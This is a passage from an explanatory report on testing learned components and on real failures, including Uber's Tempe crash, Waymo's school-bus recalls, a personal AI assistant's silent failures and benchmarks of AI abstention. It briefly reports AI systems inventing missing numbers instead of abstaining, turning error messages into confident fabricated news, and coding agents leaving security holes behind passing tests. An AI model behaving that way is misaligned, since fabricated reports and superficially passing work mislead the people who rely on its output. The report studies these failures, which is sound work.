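The check catches only answers that vary, so an error that the model gives twice passes. Such errors explain many of the remaining wrong answers. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) concludes that methods for detecting false answers generally detect inconsistency instead of incorrectness. Inconsistency and incorrectness often occur together, and the paper reports inconsistency of over 50% on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, which has medical questions. But these methods would not distinguish a misconception that the model repeats every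 time from knowledge.

### Questions that have no answer

SimpleQA questions have correct answers that the model may not have learned, but other questions can't be answered. For example, if someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving its weight, the model should ask for the weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects over 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some contain a false premise, some concern things nobody knows, and others leave out a necessary detail. The team made more by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary maths and science problems.

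One study tested 20 language models and measured how often each abstained when it should have. An answer counted as abstention if it asked for more information or pointed out the problem. Results ranged from nearly perfect on a set of well-known unanswerable questions to almost zero on a medical set with missing details. Larger models were hardly better, although they usually do better on standard benchmarks. Versions of Llama with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) abstained about equally often.

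Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It also fell on maths problems, which developers use most heavily to train such models. When a problem lacked a number, the reasoning models often made one up and used it to solve the problem. Letting one of them reason at greater length raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

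The team also tested one model, Tülu 3, at successive stages of its training. The first two stages after basic text prediction mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing details. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, reduced abstention. This is closer to a direct test of Kalai's argument than the benchmark scores are, because the behaviour changed when the reward did. But the test covered only one family of models, and the last stage also used different training material.

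In many cases the written reasoning expressed doubt that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models' internal workings contain information about whether a problem can be solved, but that their answers often don't reflect it. If so, developers may only need to make better use of the information already in the models, not add much more. In Kirichenko's tests, a prompt that described when to abstain helped without causing many needless refusals.

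Two things weaken the results of *AbstentionBench*. A small language model classified which answers were abstentions, and its labels matched human judgements only 88% of the time. The tested models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and raising the reasoning effort of one of them, OpenAI's o1, gave mixed results. The more recent SimpleQA tests suggest that newer models are still overconfident, but they used answerable questions, so they don't show whether newer models still invent missing numbers.

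### Whether different models make the same mistakes

One model's repeated errors can look like knowledge. Comparing its answers with those of another company's model would be a good check if the two failed independently. The Eckhardt–Lee model gives reason to doubt that they do, and the programs that AI systems wrote for Ron and colleagues' missile-defence experiment did fail together. Several studies have looked for shared errors in multiple-choice tests, where it is easy to see whether two models picked the same wrong option.

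*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. All 37 got 160 of the questions wrong. If they had chosen among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six more, 36 did. Some of this agreement occurred because the official answer was wrong and the models were right. This is another instance of the oracle problem, so agreement on "errors" somewhat overstates how many misconceptions the models share.

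More accurate language models may also make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agreed when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models that shared a developer or basic design. Replacing two mediocre models with two good ones will therefore reduce the number of errors, but the second model will catch a smaller share of the first one's errors. Some of this agreement may come from the questions themselves, since those that good models still get wrong may have one especially plausible wrong option.

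*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in models' answers to questions about Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and failed independently, their majority vote would be right on 98% of questions.

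At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that the models collectively have the answers but that voting can't extract them. If each question had four options, 15 models choosing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure is weak evidence that the models know the answers. The vote's poor result is better evidence, and suggests that a second opinion from another language model adds less than one would expect from the number of models and companies involved.

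### What learned components handle better than rules

Most of these experiments deliberately used difficult inputs. Pham and colleagues chose names because they resemble other things, and most of the language models they tested still found over two-thirds of them. A program that recognised only a list of 200 common names would have found none. GPT-5-mini found 98% of the place-like names, presumably because it could use the word "she" in the next sentence. A programmer could write a rule about "she", but would need many more to cover the other ways a text can show that it is about a person.

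A longer list would do better on this test. The ambiguous names came from public collections, some with over a million entries, so a program that looked up every word in those collections would have found all of them. But it would also have flagged May, Brown and Jordan when they meant a month, a colour and a country. Unlike a list, a language model can often distinguish between these meanings. Pham and colleagues suggest combining the two by giving a language model access to a store of rare names and known weaknesses.

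Learned components can also be easier to adapt. According to Pham and colleagues, the older name detectors can outperform language models on the kind of text they were trained on, but small changes in context can cause them to make errors. A language model may adjust to a new kind of text after a few examples in its instructions. An engineer who corrects a rule about titles can work out which names it affects, but nobody can be sure how far a language model's adjustment extends. The example of Italys raised GPT-5-mini's recall to 93% for mineral-like names but only to 79% for company-like names.

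Amr Eladawy might well have been better off with a learned component. The rule that probably shortened his name looked only at the letters MR at the end. A model trained on millions of bookings could also use the surname, and might learn that passengers called Eladawy are far more often named Amr than known by the initial A. It would then read ELADAWY/AMR correctly for him and most passengers like him. But a passenger who really was Mr A. Eladawy would get a normal-looking ticket in the name of Amr.

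## Failures of learned components in deployed systems

Researchers usually test a language model by giving it a question and grading the answer. In a deployed system, other software controls what the model receives and what happens to its output. A mistake in that software can lead to a false result even if the model behaves as it did in the tests.

### An error message that became news

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that Wu designed and operates. The assistant has run on a single Mac since March 2026. It uses language models from eight providers to carry out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing an evening digest, and sends the results to its user as chat messages.

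Every night, one job looks for connections among about 290 notes. A language model first picks out noteworthy points from the notes, and the job saves them in a cache, a store of intermediate results. A second request then asks a model to find themes in the saved points and write them up. One night, this went wrong in five steps:

1. A note contained an invalid character from a web page.
2. The program that prepares requests for the model failed when it reached that character, so it sent an incomplete request.
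3. The software that passes requests to the model rejected this one with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. The job printed the message on the same output channel as the points from the notes, and saved everything on that channel in the cache.
5. The second request therefore gave the model error messages where there should have been points from notes. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models, and the assistant sent it out as a routine digest.

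The programmers had assumed that everything on the channel came from the notes. Wu's most important repair was a single instruction that sends error messages to a separate channel. A simpler program would probably have copied "HTTP Error 400" into the digest, where the user would have noticed it, but the language model turned it into a plausible but wrong output. Error codes appear in articles about websites in trouble, so such an article was a likely continuation, and models tend to guess when they should abstain.

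Wu counts three other fabrications. In one, the assistant had stored a system alert in the chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions to give a program access to the whole disk. In another, a model received a list of research papers related to the user's project and announced a software release that had never happened. In the third, a request to a model failed and a simple filter filled a weekly review with leftover headings instead, but the job recorded that the model had worked. The review looked normal enough that the problem went unnoticed for weeks.

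Most of the other 18 incidents could have happened in a system without language models. For example, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days because macOS was blocking access to it. It also blocked the tools that should have diagnosed the problem, so they returned empty results, which the assistant recorded as normal. One incident did depend on a model's behavior. A program expected the model's output in groups of three lines, and when the model left out a line, every later item moved up one place. Users then received messages with a row of separator characters as the title.

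### What the tests and checks missed

At the end of the study, the assistant had 4,286 unit tests, each covering a small piece of code, and 827 automated checks of its settings and rules. Most of them passed throughout the incidents. Sixty-seven of the checks could not have failed, because they had been running an empty piece of code for months. Wu discovered this by breaking something on purpose and finding that a new check still passed.

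People reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the silent failures. They noticed, for instance, that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had never arrived. Wu now sets aside half an hour a week to read the output as an ordinary user would.

Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the automated checks in place beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them, though they might have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the checks didn't cover that type of problem at all. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from happening again.

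The 0% is less surprising than it sounds, because a failure that a check prevented would never have become an incident and so would not be in the sample. Wu makes this point about the unit tests, but it also applies to the checks. The 87% is largely a judgement about what the new checks would do, since most of these failures have had no chance to recur. The 4,286 figure is the final number of tests, including some Wu added in response to the incidents.

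The percentages come from one system and one author, who also runs the system. Anthropic's Claude helped build the assistant, write the incident reports and draft the paper, and no independent reviewer classified the failures. Wu acknowledges that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner. The accounts of individual incidents are better evidence, because the code and reports are public, so anyone can follow the steps. They show that a system can pass many tests and still have serious silent failures, but not how often this happens.

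### Insecure code that passed its tests

In a larger study, *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for silent failures in code written by AI agents, which are programs that let a language model plan a task, write code and run it. It was a laboratory experiment, but unlike Wu's study, it used a fixed set of tasks that every system attempted. The 150 tasks were security-related Python programming problems, and the seven agent frameworks tested all used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Of the 1,050 attempts, 1,030 produced valid output.

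The team first checked whether the code could be parsed and whether it passed the available functional tests. It then ran a program that searches for known insecure patterns, and scored how easily an attacker might exploit the code. If code passed the first two checks but failed at least one of the others, the team counted it as a possible silent failure. This produced 252 candidates, and a manual review confirmed 170 of them, including 39 with less direct evidence.

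| What the agent did | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left out a protection the task needed | 82 | 48% |
| Added a weakness that wasn't there before | 52 | 31% |
| Added a protection that was incomplete | 36 | 21% |

In one task, an agent worked on code that built a command from a user's input and ran it. An attacker can exploit such code by typing a second command after the expected text. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs, and more tests of the same kind would have passed too.

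Incomplete protections had the highest average risk score. They may also mislead someone reviewing the code, who can see that it contains a defence. For example, one agent tried to keep users out of certain folders by comparing file paths as plain text, which can miss other ways of writing the same path.

Several of the frameworks had the model review its own work in a separate role, but in the confirmed cases this reviewer rarely flagged the weakness. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 failures. Such overlap would be expected because all seven frameworks used the same model, much as NATS's main and backup systems ran the same software. But the frameworks were also given the same tasks and instructions, so the experiment can't separate the influence of these from the model's.

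The 170 failures are 17% of the valid attempts, but this is not an estimate of how much agent-written code is insecure, because every task concerned security and the team chose many of the later tasks to find more examples of particular patterns. Newer models may also do better. The classification involved some judgement. A second author independently reviewed 35 candidates and agreed with the first reviewer on 28 of them about whether the weakness was real, partial or a false alarm.

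### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one person in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what the software had done.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. Under Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 40 metres to stop. The software didn't brake because it kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's way.

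The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on the object's type. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually had the goal of continuing along that lane. But whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the positions recorded before the change. An object it could not identify had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

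| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
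| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object with only one recorded position. A single position doesn't show which way something is moving, so she usually seemed to be standing still. When the classification stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, in the same direction as the car. Her earlier positions, taken together, would have shown that she was walking across the road from left to right.

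The design also made little allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software could assign a pedestrian near a crosswalk the goal of crossing, but it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians elsewhere. According to the NTSB, it might still have predicted a crossing from a person's speed and direction if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so the missing goal probably wasn't the direct cause of the wrong predictions.

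Still, pedestrians crossing there were foreseeable. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, and a brick pattern on the median looked like a path, although signs told pedestrians not to cross. On one day in June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians along that stretch, though a nearby musical event probably raised the number.

The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited a second before acting, as Uber had designed it to do in emergencies. The company was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason, so the delay gave the software time to verify the danger and the operator time to take over. But the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. When it ended, a collision was unavoidable, and the car was designed not to brake at full force if doing so would only soften an impact. The car sounded an alarm, began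 to slow down gradually, and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. According to BTW Media, the NTSB determined that her failure to monitor the road was the probable cause of the crash, and also faulted Uber's risk assessment and its oversight of operators. Uber's design relied on an attentive operator to handle cases the software couldn't, but the software gave her 0.2 seconds' warning.

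Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as possible even when it can't avoid a collision. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is a good sign that Uber fixed this fault, but the engineers already knew about this case.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

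Many US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a robotaxi with no safety operator, run by Alphabet's company Waymo, stopped at such a bus and then drove round it while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation in October. NHTSA judged it very likely that similar incidents had happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and had passed 100 million miles in July (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

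The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 more incidents that autumn. It asked Waymo to stop driving while students were being picked up or dropped off, according to an email to the company from Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office. Waymo declined because it believed that its software updates were sufficient, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. By then, according to the district's letter quoted in School Bus Fleet, five of the 19 violations had happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place.

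In December, Waymo formally recalled 3,067 cars, although it had finished updating them by 17 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for 3,000 Vehicles* (2025). In certain circumstances, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus would move off before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm, according to Waymo's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The description also mentions features that keep Waymo's cars from holding up "priority vehicles". A rule about clearing the way may therefore have conflicted with the rule about waiting, but this is only an inference.

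The problem continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The software had abstained and passed the question to a person, as one would want in a doubtful case, but the person answered incorrectly.

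The NTSB is also investigating incidents on 14 January and 25 March, the second of which Audacy reported. Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher, concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not completely solve the problem. He expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Waymo has recalled software for other reasons too:

- NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* concerns collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Nobody was injured.
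- NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* followed an incident on 20 April 2026 in which an empty car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit.
- NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* concerns cars that drove at speed in freeway construction zones.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl who had stepped out quickly from between two stopped cars. Like the victim in Tempe, she was crossing mid-block, away from a crosswalk, but this car had been travelling at 17 mph and braked. She reported minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) doesn't yet give a cause, and a careful human driver might have hit her too.

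### Where the fault lay

It is tempting to put all of these failures down to unusual inputs, but the records point to different causes:

- **An unfamiliar input.** A learned component may misread something unlike its training examples. This could explain the trouble with chains and floodwater. It is also possible that the software recognised them and chose a bad response.
- **A wrong assumption in the surrounding code.** Wu's assistant stored error messages as if they came from notes, and Uber's software discarded positions that were still useful. A better model would not have corrected either piece of code.
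- **A known case handled badly.** Waymo's engineers knew about school buses, and its cars often stopped for them before driving on. Many of the tasks in Bai's experiment named the weakness that the agent was supposed to repair.

One accident can have more than one of these causes. A woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road may have been unfamiliar to Uber's classifier, which would help explain why her classification kept changing. Each time it changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. A stable classification would have prevented this, but if the software had kept her positions despite the changes, it could have predicted her path without classifying her correctly. Keeping the positions is the more useful fix because it also works for other objects that the classifier can't identify.

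More pictures of school buses, however, would do little to keep a car from setting off too early after it has stopped for one. They also would not have corrected the remote assistant's answer.

### How many failures, out of how many chances

An incident record gives the number of failures that somebody noticed. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of occasions when the system could have failed in that way, and the rate depends heavily on which ones are counted.

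Waymo's cars drive two million miles a week. If the 19 incidents in Austin happened over 15 weeks, the cars drove about 30 million miles in that time, or 1.6 million miles per incident. Most of those miles had no stopped school bus, so the number of incidents per school bus encounter is more relevant. Waymo claims that its cars safely handle thousands of these encounters a week, as reported by Carrier Management (2026). If "thousands" means 2,000, the rate is about one incident in 1,600 encounters. But the encounters took place across the country, whereas the 19 incidents come from one school district. If a tenth of the encounters were in Austin, the rate there was one in 160. It would be higher still if Waymo's figure includes moving buses.

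Waymo claims its cars have 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Even if these figures are right, they count only crashes, and none of the 19 incidents led to one. A car could therefore have an excellent crash record and still pass school buses illegally. The lack of collisions is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if each illegal pass had a 15% chance of hitting somebody, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of 19 passes without a collision.

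A fair comparison would count how often human drivers pass stopped school buses. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. The bus had cameras that film vehicles passing it illegally, so a school district with such cameras could count violations by both human and automated drivers. To work out how often each kind passes a stopped bus, the district would also need to count the vehicles that waited.

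## Testing a learned component before release

Suppose an airline replaces the rule about MR with a learned parser, a model that splits an entry such as ELADAWY/AMR into surname, given name and title. Its engineers train the model on old bookings and test it on 20,000 others, of which it gets 99.7% right. Before releasing it, they need to know which passengers the 60 errors affect, and which errors those 20,000 bookings could not have revealed.

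### Slices

A *slice* is a subgroup of inputs whose error rate engineers measure separately. The overall error rate is an average over the slices, weighted by size, so a small slice barely affects it. For example, in 0.3% of airline bookings, the agent might type no title but the given name might end in the letters of one, as Amr ends in MR and Alexandr in DR. Yasir would also belong to this slice if the airline accepts Sir as a title. A parser that mistook those letters for a title in all of these bookings, and made no other errors, would still be 99.7% accurate.

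Overall accuracy could even lead the airline to choose the wrong parser. A second parser that correctly read 95% of the names in this slice and 99.6% of all other names would score 99.6% overall, slightly less than the first. But the first parser would get Amr Eladawy's name wrong every time an agent left out his title.

A random sample contains few examples of a small slice. The 20,000 bookings include about 60 from this slice, and if the parser read all 60 correctly, the 3/n rule would only put its error rate on the slice below 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 examples, or about 100,000 random bookings, so searching old records for names with these endings takes less work. Even with 300 examples per slice, if the airline tests 20 slices that each have an error rate of 1%, about one of them will pass without an error.

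Testing on slices misses any group that nobody thought to define, and good results on a slice can hide a weakness. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested two models, BERT and RoBERTa, that judge whether a text is positive or negative. On film reviews that contained a negation, the models were right 91.5% and 93.9% of the time. But BERT failed on 85% of simple sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". RoBERTa failed on 7% of these, but on 30% of sentences with a longer gap between the negation and the word it applied to. Many of the reviews probably contained other words that revealed the verdict. Similarly, results on a slice of all names ending in MR would look fine if agents had typed a separate title for most of them.

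### Simple cases with known answers

Ribeiro and colleagues designed CheckList, a method for finding such weaknesses. It is a form of *behavioural testing*, in which testers judge a program by its outputs without looking at how it works. Testers using CheckList list the abilities that a task needs, such as handling typing errors or negation, and write up to three kinds of test for each.

| Kind of test | Example for the name parser | Expected result |
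| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum functionality: a simple case with a known answer | SMITH/YASIR MR | Smith, Yasir, Mr |
| Invariance: a change that should not matter | SMITH/JOHN MR becomes smith/john mr | The same three parts |
| Directional expectation: a change with a known effect | SMITH/JOHN MR becomes SMITH/JOHN DR | Only the title changes |

A short program can combine 200 surnames, 200 given names and five titles into 200,000 entries. The tester knows every right answer because the program built the entries from known parts. But the tests cover only the names on the lists, so a tester who uses the most popular American names will not test a name such as Amr.

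Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that judge whether customers' messages are positive or negative. Replacing one person's name with another in a tweet should not change the result, but it did in 15% of cases for Google's service, 9% for Amazon's and 2% for Microsoft's. The team behind Microsoft's service already had tests for negation and emojis, and turned bug reports into new tests. In about five hours with CheckList, the team came up with roughly 30 more tests, ran about 20 of them, and found many bugs it hadn't known about.

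In a more controlled comparison, 18 people spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found 2.2 significant bugs on average. Those with short descriptions of the abilities to test found 5.5, and those who also had software for filling in templates found 6.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from a list of things to try. Each group had only six people, and participants rated the severity of the bugs they found themselves, though another person's ratings gave nearly the same totals. For the name parser, McKenzie's 40 false assumptions about names could serve as the list.

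These models date from around 2019, but testers can run the same kinds of tests on newer ones. The invariance and directional tests come from an older technique that researchers now apply to large language models on a much larger scale.

### Comparing two answers when nobody knows the right one

For most old bookings, the engineers don't have the passport that would serve as the test oracle. *Metamorphic testing* doesn't need an oracle. The tester runs a program on two related inputs and checks a relation that should hold between the outputs. For example, adding MR as a separate title must not change the given name the parser returns. If the parser reads ELADAWY/AMR as A and ELADAWY/AMR MR as AMR, the tester knows that something may be wrong without knowing the passenger's name.

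The disagreement doesn't show which answer is wrong, and there may be no error if the passenger is a Mr A. Eladawy. The test is still useful because it finds entries that the parser should not settle alone. The engineers could let the parser ask the agent about these entries instead of answering, and count that as a pass.

Testers have to choose relations carefully. For example, a good parser might use the surname Eladawy to work out that AMR is probably a name. The seemingly safe requirement that changing the surname must not change the given name would penalise the parser for doing this.

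Metamorphic testing also misses errors that are the same in both outputs. A parser that wrongly returned A for both entries would satisfy the relation. Kalai's self-check, in which a model answers each question twice, misses errors that the model repeats.

Metamorphic testing is popular for language models because it doesn't require people to label the right answers. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 560,000 tests on three models, using 36 metamorphic relations. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a tool that automates such tests and lets users add their own relations, tasks and models. Its evaluation covers GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, which are all old now.

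### Random characters and made-up names

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program random or malformed input and watching for crashes and hangs. Barton Miller and his colleagues popularized the method in 1990 by sending random characters to Unix utilities. The tester needs no oracle except the assumption that a program shouldn't crash. In the airline's system, fuzzing might find an invalid character that breaks the code around the model, like the one that set off the false news story in Wu's assistant.

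Fuzzing would also produce names like Amr, but it wouldn't detect the error because it checks only for crashes. One in 676 random strings of capital letters ends in MR, so 100,000 strings would include about 148. For each one, the parser would remove the last two letters and return a normal-looking record without crashing.

*Property-based testing* combines generated inputs with a stronger check. The tester writes a *generator*, which makes up valid inputs, and a *property*, a statement that should be true for all of them. For the parser, the generator could build each entry from a made-up surname, a given name and sometimes a title. The property is that the parser returns those same parts. If the parser fails on SMITH/QXTOMR, a Python library such as Hypothesis searches for simpler entries that still fail. It might end with A/AMR, which makes the cause easy to see.

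Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default, which is too few here. If the given names are random letters and half of the entries have no title, one entry in 1,352 will end in an MR that belongs to the name. A run of 100 inputs has a 7% chance of including one, and the tester would need about 4,000 inputs for a 95% chance. Drawing some names from real lists in several languages would help. It would also make the test fairer, since the model may misread QXTOMR because nobody has a name like that.

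A property-based test of an ordinary program normally fails if it finds one counterexample. A learned parser will nearly always produce one if given enough inputs, so this standard would block nearly every release. The airline should instead measure how often each property fails for each kind of name, and set limits on those rates. It should also repeat the tests whenever it retrains the model, because two copies with the same overall accuracy can make different errors, as D'Amour and colleagues found with image classifiers.

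### Tests written by language models

Writing good properties takes time and knowledge of the program, which is one reason programmers use them less than ordinary tests with fixed examples. Researchers have therefore tried having AI agents write the properties. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties, ran tests, and reported the failures it judged to be bugs.

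The agent wrote 984 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged that 56% described real bugs and 32% described bugs worth reporting to the developers. They often disagreed at first and had to discuss their verdicts. When Claude ranked all the reports, 18 of the 21 with the top score were valid. One report described a function that was supposed to split a collection into chunks but repeatedly returned the first chunk. The output was wrong but plausible, because each chunk looked normal. The developers accepted a fix.

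Maaz and colleagues estimate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug. They assume that 56% of all the reports were valid, but the sample behind that figure left out the fifth of reports that Claude had scored lowest. If none of those were valid, the cost rises to about $12, which is still cheap compared with a programmer's time.

An agent can't always tell an error from an intended result. One agent reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The developers replied that this was intentional, because the function also handles the Julian calendar, though they agreed that it was confusing.

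Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, used the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs, including databases and compilers. They reported 180 bugs to the developers, who have so far confirmed 109 and rejected three. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or similar errors, and the other 156 were wrong results. For example, a program that lists when scheduled jobs will run included midnight on a Monday for a job scheduled only for Sundays, Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays.

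The compilers allow a direct comparison with fuzzing. The fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes and another, GrayC, found four. The agent's tests also found four, all missed by both fuzzers. The fuzzers had an advantage because they covered the whole of each compiler, while the agent's tests covered only 30 features of each. But neither fuzzer checks whether a compiled program gives the right result, so running them longer would not have exposed such errors.

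The low number of rejected reports makes the agent's tests look better than they were, because another AI agent and then the researchers had filtered the failures first. When the researchers examined 30 unfiltered failures, only nine were real bugs. With so few examples, the true share could be from 17% to 48%. An airline that used such an agent would need staff to go through the false alarms.

Two other problems could affect tests of a name parser. Some of the agent's tests discard inputs that the program rejects, so they can't detect when it rejects valid ones. A parser that refused every hyphenated surname would pass such a test. The agent may also find a failure and then stop generating the inputs that cause it. In one case, it reported a bug that the final version of its test no longer covered. Naziri and colleagues therefore recommend judging an agent by its reports as well as its tests.

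Another approach uses a language model to translate source code into a mathematical description, which a separate program analyses for every possible input. *Imandra CodeLogician* (Lin, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding this analysis closed a gap of 41 to 47 percentage points in language models' accuracy on questions about code, including questions about edge cases. The company that wrote the paper sells the analysis software and designed the benchmark, so the result needs independent confirmation. Such a tool could list "ends in MR, no separate title" as a distinct case in the old booking software for someone to examine, but a learned parser has no line of code about MR for the tool to find.

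### Conditions that have to coincide

The error in Amr's name occurs only when two conditions are met: the name ends like a title, and the agent leaves the title out. A tester who lists ten yes-or-no conditions has 2^10 = 1,024 combinations to try. *Combinatorial testing* requires fewer tests because it covers every combination of values for any few conditions, rather than for all ten. Six tests are enough to cover every combination for any two conditions.

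| Condition | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First name ends like a title | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agent typed no title | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Middle name | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Hyphen in surname | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apostrophe in surname | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| More than 49 characters | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
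| Accented letter | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lower-case letters | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Passenger is a child | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Several passengers in one entry | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every condition is absent in test 1, and each is present in a different set of three of the other five tests. Any two of these sets share at least one test, where both conditions are present, and each set includes a test that the other lacks, where only one condition is present. Test 1 covers the case where both are absent. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so this design can handle at most ten conditions.

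These six tests would probably still miss the error in Amr's name. Only tests 2 and 3 combine a name that ends like a title with a missing title, and in both the passenger also has a middle name. An entry such as ELADAWY/AMR MOHAMED doesn't end in MR, so the parser may read it correctly. The error therefore needs a third condition, that the passenger has no middle name. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, so six tests cannot cover them all. Twelve tests can cover all eight combinations for every set of three among the ten conditions.

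Whether testing pairs of conditions is enough in practice depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a real failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. The NASA percentages come from *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

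| Software | Evidence | Conditions needed | Most in any failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NASA data system | 329 error reports | One in 67%, up to two in 93%, up to three in 98% | 4 |
| Medical devices | 109 recalls | Up to two in 97% | 4 |
| Web browser and server | Bug databases | Up to two in over 70% | 6 |

Kuhn (2012) describes a failure that occurred only when the altitude was set to 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres per minute.

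More recent work is consistent with these figures. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved no more than six conditions. Testing only pairs of conditions is less reliable, and could have found between 50% and 97% of the faults in studies that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite. The four conditions behind the NATS failure are within the range that NIST recommends testing, but tests that covered only pairs could easily have missed the combination.

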